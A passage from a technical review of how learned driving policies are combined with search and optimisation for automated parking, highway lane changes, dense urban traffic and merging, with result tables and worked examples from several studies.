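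| Task | Hybrid A* | Experience-Based Heuristic Search | PPO | SAC | HOPE with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, normal | 99.4 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| Perpendicular, complex | 99.2 | 92.4 | 82.9 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Parallel, normal | 90.2 | 95.3 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 99.7 |
| Parallel, complex | 60.2 | 89.1 | 69.0 | 29.6 | 99.4 |
| Parallel, extreme | 16.8 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 18.9 | 97.5 |
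| Recorded car park, normal | 98.7 | 91.8 | 65.2 | 33.3 | 99.4 |
| Recorded car park, complex | 85.6 | 61.4 | 34.2 | 32.7 | 98.0 |

The learned heuristic improved the search at all three levels of parallel parking but made it worse in all four perpendicular categories, by 24 points in the complex recorded scenes. This is probably because the network gave poor estimates in scenes unlike those it had trained on, which led the search to explore the wrong places.

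In the extreme parallel spaces, the method still failed more than half the time, far short of the perfect record of 2018, and a plain PPO policy did better. *HOPE* gives no result for the Q-network driving alone, so the table does not show how many of its failures the search prevented.

*HOPE* concludes that the plain learned policies did not outperform Hybrid A*. That is true for most of the table, but PPO did better in the two tightest kinds of parallel parking, by more than 40 points at the extreme level.

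### How HOPE combines a policy with exact geometry

HOPE's own planner adds two pieces of geometry to a PPO or SAC policy. At each step it works as follows:

1. For every steering angle, compute the longest step the car can take without hitting anything. The planner has stored in advance how far the car's outline reaches in each direction for each possible movement, so it only has to compare these distances with the measured distances to the obstacles.
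2. Let the network propose a steering angle and a step length. This *action mask* lowers the probability of unsafe actions and shortens any step that would end in a collision.
3. If the car is within about 10 metres of the target, compute the two shortest Reeds-Shepp curves to it. If one of them hits nothing, follow it instead of the network.

This is much less than a search through sequences of actions. The mask checks one step ahead, and the curve test checks all the way to the goal but only along two paths. Even so, the combination with SAC succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases in every category.

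The mask seems to account for most of the gain. When the team stopped applying it to the actions, success in extreme parallel parking fell from 97.5% to 23.4% with SAC and from 94.2% to 62.4% with PPO, close to the rates of the plain policies. Restricting the curves to the last metre before the target barely changed the results there. It lowered the SAC version's success rate by 9 points in the complex recorded scenes, although the paper reports an effect of under 5%. The team regards both additions partly as training aids, since they help the policy collide less and succeed more often as it learns. The results therefore do not separate the geometry's effect during training from its effect on the road.

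The mask and the curves could not make up for a lack of training on harder tasks. A PPO version that used both but had trained only on normal tasks succeeded in 64.6% of extreme cases, compared with 94.2% after training at all levels.

The general pattern also holds for a related planner. *RL-OGM-Parking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same combination to obstacle maps built from laser scans. In scenes from real underground garages, it succeeded in 87.2% of cases, compared with 77.6% for Hybrid A*, 23.1% for plain SAC and 21.8% for plain PPO.

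### Why Hybrid A* runs out of time

In tight spaces, Hybrid A* can rarely finish early with a Reeds-Shepp curve, because the curve usually hits something. The search then has to build almost the whole manoeuvre from its own short segments. In *HOPE*'s tests, the curves alone solved 36.9% of the normal perpendicular tasks but only 0.3% of the extreme parallel ones.

Those segments also have to be shorter. In the tightest parallel space, a car between its neighbours can move only about 0.6 metres forward or back, so no 1-metre segment fits. With 0.3-metre segments, a 6-metre manoeuvre takes 20 segments instead of 6, and every extra segment multiplies the number of possible sequences.

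Tuning does not remove this problem. Tao and colleagues tried twelve settings of Hybrid A* on their 51 tight layouts, and success ranged from 29.4% to 47.1%. Reducing the cell size from 0.5 to 0.1 metres lowered success from 47.1% to 37.3%, even though smaller cells should help the search through narrow gaps. It also raised the average planning time from 0.74 to 3.64 seconds, which suggests that the search was using up its budget on near-identical poses.

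In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest breakdown of failures. They reconstructed five real parking areas as photorealistic simulations and ran each planner 200 times. All figures are percentages.

| Planner | Parked | Collided | Ran out of time | Left the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A* | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| ParkingE2E, which imitates demonstrations | 34.0 | 46.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
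| REAP, trained by reinforcement | 68.5 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| ParkingWorld | 88.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

Hybrid A* never collided. It can fail only by finding no path, in which case the car stays where it started. A policy always outputs a next action, so it may hit something or move back and forth until time runs out. In 20 attempts per planner on a real car, Hybrid A* parked 7 times and timed out 13 times, while ParkingWorld parked 16 times, timed out 3 times and came too close to an obstacle once.

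A planned path that is free of collisions can still be hard to drive. Yao, Luo and Xue (2026), in *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories*, tested Hybrid A* in confined spaces. It found a path in 92.1% of cases, but the simulated car completed only 55.3% of the tasks, and 40% of the paths it tried to follow ended in a collision or outside the drivable area. The paths had many abrupt changes of curvature, which a steering controller cannot follow exactly.

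Hybrid A*'s success rate also depends heavily on the test. It is 99.4% in *HOPE*'s easiest category and 6.0% in the hardest category of a benchmark described below. A new planner's lead over Hybrid A* is therefore weak evidence that the planner is good unless the tests are known to be hard and the search well tuned.

### Policies that collide or shuffle

Tao and colleagues' planner has no search at run time, and their original policy shuffled. It chose a new action every 8 centimetres, parked in 62.7% of the layouts and changed direction 53.4 times per path on average, compared with 3.2 times for Hybrid A*. They then trained a policy to choose four small movements at once, a technique called *action chunking*. Success rose to 92.2%, and direction changes fell to 4.3 per path. A policy that commits to about 30 centimetres at a time makes a quarter as many decisions, so it can explore long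 manoeuvres more easily during training.

The 92.2% figure probably overstates the policy's performance, because the last stage of training used the same starting poses as the test. The policy also became less reliable in open spaces, which Tao and colleagues attribute to a lack of such scenes in training. A Reeds-Shepp curve would often solve these cases, but the team left combinations with classical planning to future work.

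ParkingWorld also improves the policy before deployment. It starts from *REAP* (2026), a camera-based policy designed for very narrow bays. When the policy fails during further training, the simulator returns the car to an earlier pose and a human operator drives it out of trouble. The training data then include both the failed attempt and the successful correction. In effect, the operator does the searching for the policy, but only during training.

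This cut collisions from 22% to 4% but timeouts only from 9.5% to 8%, so two thirds of the remaining failures were timeouts. The reward penalises moving less than a centimetre between steps, but a car can avoid the penalty by shuffling back and forth. ParkingWorld has no run-time search, so Yu and colleagues' tests do not show whether search would solve the 8% of cases that still time out. They also trained and tested in the same five parking areas, so the policy might do worse elsewhere.

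### Refining an action without looking ahead

*A Diffusion-Refined Planner with Reinforcement Learning Priors for Space-Constrained Parking* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) corrects the policy's action at run time. In a narrow space, the good combinations of steering and step length form a thin band, and a policy that samples from a bell-shaped distribution sometimes picks an action outside that band. In one pose examined in the paper, this happened in about 4% of draws. If the rate were the same throughout a 20-step manoeuvre, more than half of all attempts would include at least one poor action.

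Their planner, DRIP, uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn a noisy input into a clean one in small steps. They ran a SAC policy in 7,000 training scenes and trained the diffusion model on its successful drives. At run time, the policy proposes an action and the model refines it in five steps. This is not search, because the model does not simulate what happens after the action.

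On 200 hard test scenes, Hybrid A* succeeded in 6.0% of attempts, the SAC policy in 43.2%, and DRIP, which corrects the policy's proposal with a diffusion model, in 65.9%. Over all 700 scenes, the rates were 57.1%, 75.5% and 85.9%. All three planners could use a direct curve to the goal. Jiang and colleagues also adjusted the policy's network while training the diffusion model, so DRIP's 10-point gain over the SAC policy across all scenes does not come from the run-time correction alone. When the correction started from the policy's proposal but the training was not adapted to that starting point, success fell to 72.1%, below the original policy's 75.5%.

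The test allowed 50 actions per attempt. In the hard scenes, the SAC policy used 40 on average and changed gear 23 times, so many of its failures were probably timeouts after repeatedly moving back and forth. DRIP used 33 actions and changed gear 17 times.

Simple search might recover some of these cases. In one hard parallel space, the SAC policy succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and DRIP in 9. Since the obstacles do not move, a planner could simulate the policy ten times with different random draws and drive the first path that works. At a 30% success rate per attempt, at least one of the ten would succeed 97% of the time. This does not help where the policy never succeeds. In a reconstructed garage with an obstacle jutting out in front of the bay, the SAC policy failed all five attempts, while DRIP succeeded in four.

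### The same policy with and without help

Some developers have kept the tree search and tried to guide it better. In *Speeding Up Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning in MCTS for Automated Parking*, Zheng, Zhang and Xu (2024) trained a value estimator and a policy on the results of earlier searches and used both to guide Monte Carlo tree search. In *NeuralParker*, Wang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of such guidance by running the same policy alone and then as a guide for Hybrid A*.

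The guided version simulates the policy once from the car's current pose. The search then adds each pose's distance from the resulting path to that pose's score, so it explores poses near the path first. Everything else, including the collision check, works as in ordinary Hybrid A*. The test used 47 difficult clips that delivery vehicles had recorded at a parking site in Beijing, and each planned path was checked in simulation. The policy alone succeeded in 60% of the clips, Hybrid A* in 67% and the guided search in 72%.

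Guided search beat the policy by 12 points, or about six clips. Most of the gain came from the search itself, since Hybrid A* without guidance was already 7 points ahead of the policy. Guidance added about 5 points, or two to three clips, which is too few to be sure of a difference.

The policy's weakness also came from its training, when the simulator checked for collisions at only one reference point on the car. By that standard, the policy succeeded in 93% of the clips. Most of its failures were paths on which the car's body would have hit something. The search checks the car's full outline, so it can reject such paths and look for others. Training with the full outline might have closed much of the gap without any search.

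Wang and colleagues also separately tested a smaller run-time step, the choice among 81 smooth curves to the target. They took policies trained with only 9 curves and tested them with all 81. Success in simulation rose from 96.5% to 97.2%, a gain no larger than the typical spread between training runs, although the paths also became smoother.

The order of search and policy also matters. In another test, Hybrid A* drove the car to within 10 metres of the target and the policy took over from there. This succeeded in 96.9% of cases, against 97.4% when the policy planned the whole route, and needed more changes of direction. The search could not account for which poses suited the policy, so it sometimes handed over in an awkward one.

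A planner can also correct its path at run time by trying again. Yao and colleagues' planner uses a large language model to propose a few intermediate poses, then computes a drivable path between them by numerical optimisation. If that fails, the model receives a description of what went wrong, such as the front corner clipping an obstacle, and proposes new poses. Given three attempts, the planner found a valid path in 94.7% of cases with this feedback and 79.8% without it.

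A stalled car can sometimes get moving again without search or a new plan. *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added hand-written rules to a camera-based policy in CARLA. The rules use limits on speed, position and elapsed time to intervene when the car brakes too late, leaves the parking area, stalls or oscillates. With the same policy, they raised the number of successful attempts from 327 to 375 out of 384. They address failures that the team had observed in one car park and rely on exact positions from the simulator, so in a different layout the car could stall in ways the rules miss.

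## How does a learned policy guide tree search in moving traffic?

In moving traffic, where other vehicles go depends on things no sensor measures, such as whether a driver is impatient or wants to turn off. Monte Carlo tree search can average over the possible futures, but each additional driver multiplies the number of futures, so it becomes more important for a learned policy to direct the search to the right actions early.

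Planners represent what the sensors cannot see with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possibilities. Suppose an oncoming driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. An attentive driver slows down within the next half second with probability 0.8, and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver does not slow down in that time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the driver is attentive to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.2. A decision problem with such hidden information is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). For example, *Hi-Drive* (2024) treats the intentions and driving styles of other road users as hidden and updates its beliefs about them from their observed behavior.

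A planner can then search as if its likeliest guess were true, which is cheap, or it can search over the whole belief.

### Guessing what kind of driver is ahead

Hoel and colleagues' planner drives a 12-metre truck on a simulated one-way highway with four lanes and about 20 cars. Every 0.75 seconds it picks one of five actions: keep the cruise control setting, lower it, raise it, or change lanes to the right or left. It first removes any action that would lead to a collision.

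The simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model for their speed and a second formula, MOBIL, for lane changes. MOBIL weighs the acceleration a driver would gain against the braking it would force on others. Eight parameters per driver, including preferred speed, following distance and politeness, determine the behaviour. The planner knows the positions and speeds of all cars within 100 metres but not these parameters, so it estimates them with a *particle filter*:

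1. Keep 500 guesses (particles), each with a full set of parameters for the surrounding drivers.
2. At the next time step, draw 500 new guesses from the old ones, favouring those with high weights, and simulate each of them one step ahead.
3. Give each guess a weight of exp(−Δv² / (2 × 0.5²)), where Δv is the difference between the predicted and the observed speed in metres per second. Multiply the weight by 0.2 if the guess predicted the wrong lane position.
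4. Add a little noise to a tenth of the guesses, so that they do not all become alike.

A guess that is off by 0.25 metres per second gets a weight of 0.88, and one that is off by 1 metre per second gets 0.14. After a few steps behind a slow car, most of the remaining guesses describe a timid driver.

The search uses only the guess with the highest weight. If a very different guess is almost as likely, the search ignores it.

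### One step of guided selection

A neural network takes the traffic situation, including the guessed driver parameters, and outputs a state value and a prior probability for each action. At each level of the tree, the search takes the action with the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) / Q_max + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN + 1) / (N(s,a) + 1)

As in the standard rule, Q is an action's average result and N is the number of times it has been tried. P is the prior, and ΣN is the total number of tries across all actions in this situation. Q_max, the largest possible return, is 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20, because the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.95. The constant c is 0.1.

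Suppose the truck is in the leftmost lane, already follows the car ahead at the minimum distance, and needs to get to the right. Three actions are then available. In this invented example the search has run 99 simulations, so c · √(ΣN + 1) is 0.1 × 10, or 1:

| Action | Prior | Tries | Average result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the setting | 0.70 | 79 | 12.0 | 0.600 + 0.70/80 = 0.609 |
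| Slow down | 0.10 | 4 | 11.9 | 0.595 + 0.10/5 = 0.615 |
| Move right | 0.20 | 16 | 11.6 | 0.580 + 0.20/17 = 0.592 |

The next simulation tries slowing down, although the network rates keeping the current setting higher. Suppose the simulation finds a gap behind the cars on the right and returns 14.9. The average for slowing down rises to 11.9 + (14.9 − 11.9) / 5, or 12.5, and its score rises to 0.642. The search then immediately tries slowing down again, and if the gap is real, that action will soon get most of the visits.

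The +1 under the square root, a small change from AlphaGo Zero, makes the search start each new situation with the action the network rates most probable instead of a random one. Hoel and colleagues also set the initial value of untried actions to the network's estimate of the situation's value, whereas AlphaGo Zero sets it to zero.

In Go, each move can lead to only a fixed number of positions, but in simulated traffic the same action never leads to exactly the same situation twice, because the other drivers accelerate with some random noise. If every simulation opened a new branch, the tree would be very wide and only one level deep. *Progressive widening* prevents this by limiting how many outcomes the search stores for each action. The search samples a new outcome only while the number stored is at most N(s,a)^0.3, where N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried action a in state s.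 Otherwise it continues from a stored outcome picked at random. An action has 2 stored outcomes after 4 tries, 4 after 100 and 8 after 1,000.

Sampling a few outcomes lets the search look further ahead, but it can miss rare events. If a driver has a 5% chance of cutting in, there is a 66% chance that none of eight sampled outcomes includes the cut-in.

### Search as the network's teacher

The network learns from the search that it guides. Training runs as follows:

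1. Start a simulated drive in random traffic and run 2,000 search iterations before every action. Replace a quarter of each prior with random noise, so that the search also tries actions that the network neglects.
2. Choose each action at random, roughly in proportion to its number of visits.
3. At the end of the drive, store each situation with the share of visits per action and the discounted return that the truck went on to collect.
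4. Adjust the network so that its priors move towards the visit shares and its values towards the returns. Repeat with the new network.

If slowing down gets 1,400 of the 2,000 visits in the example above, training moves its prior from 0.10 towards 0.7. The next search in a similar situation uses its first simulations on slowing down and can look further ahead. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this scheme *expert iteration*.

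Expert iteration can also help a policy escape a local optimum in training. If the search looks far enough ahead, it can find a manoeuvre that needs several unusual actions in a row, and the network then learns it. PPO would rarely find such a manoeuvre.

Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compared training a guided tree search with training deep Q-learning on a similar task. The guided search needed 100,000 training samples, or about 20 hours of driving, while deep Q-learning needed 2 million. But the guided search took 120 hours to train instead of 12, because each sample required many simulations. Needing fewer samples helps mainly when driving itself is expensive, as it is on real roads.

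### Missing the exit

Hoel and colleagues tested every planner on the same 100 random episodes of two highway tasks. In the first, the goal is to keep the truck close to 25 metres per second for 200 steps, with a penalty of 0.03 per lane change. In the second, the truck starts in the leftmost lane and must be in the rightmost lane when it reaches an exit 1,000 metres ahead. The reward for taking the exit is 19, the same as for driving perfectly forever afterwards, and the reward for missing it is 0.

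| Planner | Search iterations | Exits reached |
|---|---|---|
| Network and search combined | 2,000 | 100% |
| Network and search combined | 10 | about 70% |
| Plain Monte Carlo tree search | 2,000 | 70% |
| Rule-based driver | none | 54% |
| Network alone | none | 14% |

The first and last rows use the same network in the same episodes. The network alone missed the exit in 86 of them, and with search it missed none. A route to the exit existed each time, so the 86 misses were dead ends, and search got the truck out of all of them. With only 100 episodes, the true failure rate with search could still be as high as 3%.

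I would not expect an 86-point gain elsewhere, though. This network learned to guide a search and never drove by itself during training, and Hoel and colleagues do not explain why it did so badly alone. A policy trained to drive unaided would probably miss fewer exits, leaving the search less to correct. The search also predicted the other cars' motion with the same formulas the simulator used, and had to estimate only the parameters.

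The 70% for plain search may also be too low. Plain search used the same exploration constant as the guided search, 0.1, but that constant plays a different role in the standard formula. Plain search might have reached more exits with a better value.

In one scene, the truck is in the leftmost lane, 300 metres from the exit, with six cars in the other lanes. All seven vehicles drive at 21 metres per second, so the truck has about 19 decisions left. It can only reach the exit by slowing down, letting the cars pass, and then moving right several times. The rule-based driver accelerated, and another car blocked it. Plain search did not extend far enough ahead to reach the exit, so the truck stayed in its lane, since every lane change carried a penalty. The planner that combined search with the learned policy slowed down and made the exit.

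In the first task, which has no exit, a poor choice loses only a little time, and the differences were smaller. The network alone already drove faster than the rule-based driver. The combined planner did better with about 30 iterations than plain search did with 2,000, and it stopped improving beyond 1,000. Plain search changed lanes in 12% of its decisions and the combined planner in 4.6%. These results mostly show better average performance. In the one illustrated escape, the truck has to move two lanes to the left to get past two slow cars. Plain and guided search both managed it, while the rule-based driver got stuck, so the example gives no evidence about a learned policy's dead ends.

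### Searching over the whole belief

In dense city traffic, even the most likely prediction of what other road users will do often has a low probability. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) describes LeTS-Drive, a planner that searches over a belief instead of a single prediction. For each nearby road user, the belief contains probabilities for the intended route and for whether the person is attentive or distracted. Cai and Hsu simulated Meskel Square, a large junction in Addis Ababa, with 110 cars, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians who do not follow traffic rules.

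The search draws a set of *scenarios* from the belief. Each scenario fixes every road user's route and attention, along with the random events, in advance. The tree branches on the car's nine actions (three lane choices times three accelerations) and then on what the car would observe next. Branching on observations lets the planner value a cautious move for the information it reveals. For example, it can plan to creep forward and continue only if the oncoming driver slows down. A search that treats one guess as certain assigns no value to this information.

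The planner has only 0.3 seconds per decision, so LeTS-Drive shortens the search with a learned value and steers it with a learned policy π:

score = u(b,a) + c · π(a) · √(N(b) / (N(b,a) + 1))

Here b is the belief, and u is an optimistic estimate of the action's value, which the search lowers as it learns more.

Two safeguards limit the damage a bad network can do. First, the planner computes a lower and an upper limit for the value of each new situation, the lower one by simulation and the upper one from a hand-written formula, and clips the network's estimate to that range. If the limits are −40 and −10 and the network estimates −2, the search uses −10. Second, some simulations ignore the learned policy. Cai and Hsu prove that, with unlimited time, the guided search therefore reaches the same plan as the unguided one, so a poor prior can delay the right action but not exclude it permanently.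 The proof does not cover a search limited to 0.3 seconds.

They also ran the planner without clipping. It became too optimistic and seldom slowed down, and it had more near misses throughout training.

### Three ways to close the loop

Cai and Hsu compared three ways of training the networks. In the *open-loop* version, the networks learn once from the decisions of an unguided search, and the planner then uses them without further training. In the *closed-loop* version, the guided planner keeps driving, and the networks keep learning from its chosen actions and values. The third version is also closed-loop, but its policy learns by reinforcement from the rewards of the planner's drives, so errors in the planner's traffic model do not affect the policy. Each version used 300,000 data points, which took about 20 hours to collect and train on.

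The table gives the results for more than 1,000 test drives through new traffic at the same junction. A near miss is a moment when the estimated time to collision is below 0.33 seconds.

| Planner in Cai and Hsu | Near misses per 1,000 steps | Speed (m/s) | Reward gained over unguided search | Reward gained over its own network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided search | 10.0 | 3.53 | – | – |
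| Open loop | 8.5 | 3.16 | 1,540 | 8,340 |
| Closed loop, imitating the search | 5.7 | 2.74 | 4,030 | 5,190 |
| Closed loop, reinforcement | 6.6 | 3.00 | 3,950 | 35,970 |

Closing the loop clearly helped. The version that imitates the search outperformed the open-loop planner with about a tenth of the data. On two maps that were not in the training data, a junction in Shanghai and a highway in Singapore, the closed-loop planners again had the fewest near misses.

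However, the safest planner also drove 22% more slowly than the unguided search, and the reward function penalises collisions far more than slow driving. A collision at 3 metres per second loses 9,500 points, while driving at 2.74 instead of 3.53 metres per second loses about half a point per step. Avoiding one such collision offsets some 100 minutes at the lower speed. A higher reward here therefore does not mean that the car got through more situations where it had been stuck, and Cai and Hsu do not count these situations.

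Cai and Hsu describe three kinds of behaviour that a learner can settle into, which are defensive driving, aggressive driving and the desired skilful avoidance. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone became very defensive, because it collided so often early on that it rarely benefited from speed. The policy trained on the planner's drives became too aggressive, because it learned the rewards of going fast but not enough about avoiding collisions. Yet search guided by this weak policy did about as well as search guided by the much better policy in the third row, which explains the gain of 35,970. Cai and Hsu credit the weak policy's more evenly spread probabilities, which led the search to explore more actions. A car can evidently drive well with a poorly trained policy, as long as the policy doesn't rule out the alternatives. It helped that the planner's model of attentive road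 users came from the same motion model that controlled them in the simulator.

A more recent planner on the same principle shows the same pull towards caution. Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, train a PPO network alongside a belief-tree search. The network supplies value estimates, and the search stops early in branches where the network is confident. They tested it in CARLA on nine types of accident-prone scenes with a pedestrian crossing the road:

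| Planner in Pfaffmann and colleagues | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s |
| Belief search alone | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s |

HyPlan crashed least but took 57% longer than its network alone. When the team removed the step that corrects the network's confidence, the planner ran fastest but drove least safely, because the overconfident network cut the search short. These figures are all averages, and a car that hesitated for a long time before arriving would show up only in the last column. *TreeIRL* (2025) also reports fewer collisions but less progress when a cautious learned policy guides the tree search.

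### Small search budgets

Guidance should matter most when the search is short. Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner (2020) measured this in *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics*, using a planner that chooses actions for up to eight vehicles at once and assumes they cooperate. An action combines a change in speed with a sideways shift, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and plain search draws them at random. The guided search instead draws candidate actions from two or three bell-shaped distributions that a learned network outputs for each vehicle. The team trained the network on about 1.3 million actions from the plain planner and tested it on the same 15 types of scene with new random positions.

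Up to 500 iterations, guidance raised the average success rate by about 18 percentage points. By 8,000 iterations, the advantage had almost vanished. The averages hide large differences between scenes:

- In one scene, plain search failed every time with 100 iterations and the guided search succeeded in 80% of runs. Even with 8,000 iterations, plain search only reached 70%.
- In a merging scene, the vehicle can go in front of two others, between them or behind them. Plain search improved steadily to 97% at 8,000 iterations. The guided search with three distributions peaked at 84% with 1,000 iterations and fell to 42% with 8,000.
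- In one of the hardest scenes, plain search reached 47% at 8,000 iterations, and the guided versions reached at most 12%.

Kurzer and colleagues do not explain why more search made the merging scene worse. The network may propose too few actions of the right kind, so that additional iterations only refine the wrong ones. The first scene seems to avoid this problem, but plain search had failed there, and a run counted as successful if no vehicles collided, even if they all stopped and waited.

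Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, studied a highway without lanes, on which automated cars may use the full width of the road. Each car runs its own search over 15 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration and assumes that its neighbours will hold their speed. The network learned from plain searches of 1,000 iterations. It enters the selection formula as a separate term:

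score = Q(s,a) + C₁ · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) + C₂ · P(s,a) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Because the standard exploration term does not depend on the prior, the search eventually tries every action, even one with a prior of zero. The table shows the average number of collisions in an hour of simulated traffic on a 500-metre road, at 12,000 vehicles per hour:

| Iterations | Plain search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
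| 30 | 385 | 401 |
| 50 | 64 | 95 |
| 100 | 17 | 10 |
| 200 | 9 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

The network alone had 61 collisions, fewer than the guided search had with 50 iterations or fewer. Guidance therefore helped only in the middle of the range. Peridis and colleagues blame the training data, which came from much longer searches. The formula may also contribute to the problem. Fifty iterations allow about three tries for each of 15 actions, and the search judges each try by a short random continuation. Such noisy averages can easily outweigh a good suggestion from the network. Hoel and colleagues' planner avoids this because its first iteration returns the network's choice.

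The road in this experiment has no exit to miss and no junction to block, so the results cannot show a car escaping a dead end. Average speeds were similar, at 27.5 metres per second for guided search, 27.4 for plain search and 27.0 for the network.

### When the road has changed

Hoel notes that a trained planner can only solve the types of situations it met in training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied how a guided search behaves in situations its network did not meet in training. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that meets a road closure its network has never seen. In their experiments, they trained the network on small grid mazes with two walls, then moved the gaps in the walls.

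In simulation, the search goes to where the gap used to be and gets stuck there. Moving into a wall leaves the agent in place without a penalty, so only the discount lowers the value of trying again. Suppose the network wrongly values the spot at 0.8, the detour is worth 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.95. The search has to simulate ten bumps before the spot's discounted value falls below the detour's. Each bump adds a new branch because branches represent sequences of actions, not places.

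Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes. They set the exploration constant to zero so that the search goes deep quickly, kept the useful part of the tree from one step to the next, and deleted any action that leads back to a state already on the same path. Each change helped a little alone, but all three together made the agent nearly optimal, even with a small search budget.

Of the experiments on guided tree search here, this one tests most directly whether search can overcome a network that leads it into a dead end, but it uses an 8 × 8 grid in which nothing else moves. For continuous positions, Tamassia and Böhmer suggest treating two states as the same if the distance between them is below a threshold. In traffic, that comparison would have to include the other vehicles. A car waiting at a junction stays in the same pose for several steps while a gap opens, so a rule that compared only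 the car's own position would forbid it to wait.

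## Can a learned policy keep an optimiser out of poor solutions?

A tree search builds its plan from separate actions, so it can drop one branch and try another. Many driving planners instead use a numerical optimiser, which starts from one complete trajectory and makes small adjustments until no further small adjustment lowers the cost. The cost typically adds up deviations from the desired speed and path, plus the *jerk*, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Constraints keep the trajectory on the road and clear of other vehicles. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the planner repeats this optimisation several times a second and carries out only the first command of each result.

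An optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution for the same reason that training can, because it only searches near its current solution. Some researchers therefore use a learned policy to choose the optimiser's starting point or to guide its search.

### Ahead of the other car or behind it

Suppose a car on a slip road would enter the motorway 3 metres ahead of another car if it held its speed. Let d be its lead in metres, measured between the cars' centres. The centres must stay at least 8 metres apart, so the car must merge either ahead (d ≥ 8) or behind (d ≤ −8). If the penalty for changing speed is (d − 3)², it is at least 25 for merging ahead and at least 121 for merging behind.

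An optimiser that starts from a trajectory with d = −12, which has a cost of 225, moves the car forward until d = −8 and stops because any small change would either raise the cost or cause a collision. The better solution is 16 metres further forward, and every trajectory in between hits the other car.

Such a family of solutions is called a *homotopy class*. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024), de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues put two trajectories with the same start and end in one class if one can be bent continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. They treat time as an extra dimension, so a moving car becomes a slanted column, and trajectories that pass it on different sides belong to different classes. A car merging into a line of n cars has n + 1 classes to choose from. A robot that can pass each of ten pedestrians on the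 left or the right has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The starting trajectory largely determines which family the result belongs to. If the starting trajectory changes from one planning cycle to the next, the planner may keep switching between families. A car that accelerates to merge ahead, then brakes to merge behind, then accelerates again may miss both gaps.

### Letting the policy choose the family

In their lane-merging work, Hart and colleagues use a trained policy to produce the starting trajectory:

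1. Run the policy forward in a simulator from the current traffic situation, taking its most probable action at each step. The other cars react to it, and the simulator records all positions.
2. Start the optimiser from the recorded actions. Its cost adds up the jerk, a penalty for coming too close to the recorded positions of the other cars, and the distance from the policy's trajectory.
3. Check the result for collisions. If the optimiser finds no solution, the car could fall back on emergency braking.

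The policy has to choose between merging ahead and merging behind, so the optimiser only has to refine trajectories of the chosen type. The recorded positions also include the other drivers' reactions, so the optimiser doesn't have to model them. But those drivers reacted to the policy's trajectory, so the recorded positions apply less the further the optimiser moves away from it.

The policy alone had a collision rate of about 3% when merging among four vehicles and 4% on the highway. After optimisation, both rates fell to zero over the planning horizon, and jerk fell to less than 4% of the policy's.

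This shows that the optimiser improved the policy's trajectories, but not that the policy improved the optimiser's choice of family. Hart and colleagues did not test the optimiser from any other starting trajectory. They also counted a car that never merged as successful, so a poor choice of gap would not show up in the results.

The distance term in the cost ties the optimiser even more closely to the policy's choice. In the example above, if the policy's trajectory has d = −12 and the optimiser adds (d + 12)² to the cost, merging behind costs 121 + 16 = 137 and merging ahead costs 25 + 400 = 425. Even an optimiser that compared both families would then pick merging behind, the worse option.

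Hart and colleagues argue that their method saves time. One pass through the policy network takes 2.24 milliseconds, so a 40-step trajectory takes about 90. Optimising one family of that length took about 206 milliseconds in earlier work by two of the team. Policy and optimiser together would need about 296 milliseconds, compared with 412 for optimising two families one after the other. With a processor for each family, however, optimising both would take only about 206 milliseconds, so the method would no longer save time.

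### A learned speed for dense traffic

In dense traffic, there may be no gap until another driver makes one. *Learning Interaction-aware Guidance Policies for Motion Planning in Dense Traffic Scenarios* (Brito, Agarwal and Alonso-Mora, 2021) studies merging and left turns through vehicles that start at 3 to 4 metres per second with only a few metres between them. Ten times a second, a learned policy takes observations of the vehicles just ahead and just behind and outputs a target speed rather than a starting trajectory. The optimiser's cost function penalises deviation from that speed.

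The optimiser plans only 1.5 seconds ahead. At 4 metres per second, that is 6 metres, or little more than a car's length, so it cannot compare squeezing in now with waiting for a more patient driver three cars back. The learned policy sets the target speed. A high target makes the optimiser take the next gap and a low one makes it wait, so in effect the policy chooses which kind of solution the optimiser finds.

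The team trained the policy together with the optimiser. The reward grows with speed, with penalties of 300 for a collision, 1.5 for driving too close and 1 when the optimiser finds no feasible plan. They switched off the optimiser's collision constraints during training so that it would include the consequences of pushing in front of someone who does not yield. The journal version, *Learning Interaction-Aware Guidance for Trajectory Optimization* (2022), compares this with training that kept the constraints. Rewards with the constraints rose faster for the first 12 million steps but ended up lower, because the car never learned to interact closely with others. After training, the constraints are always on, and the car brakes if there is no feasible plan.

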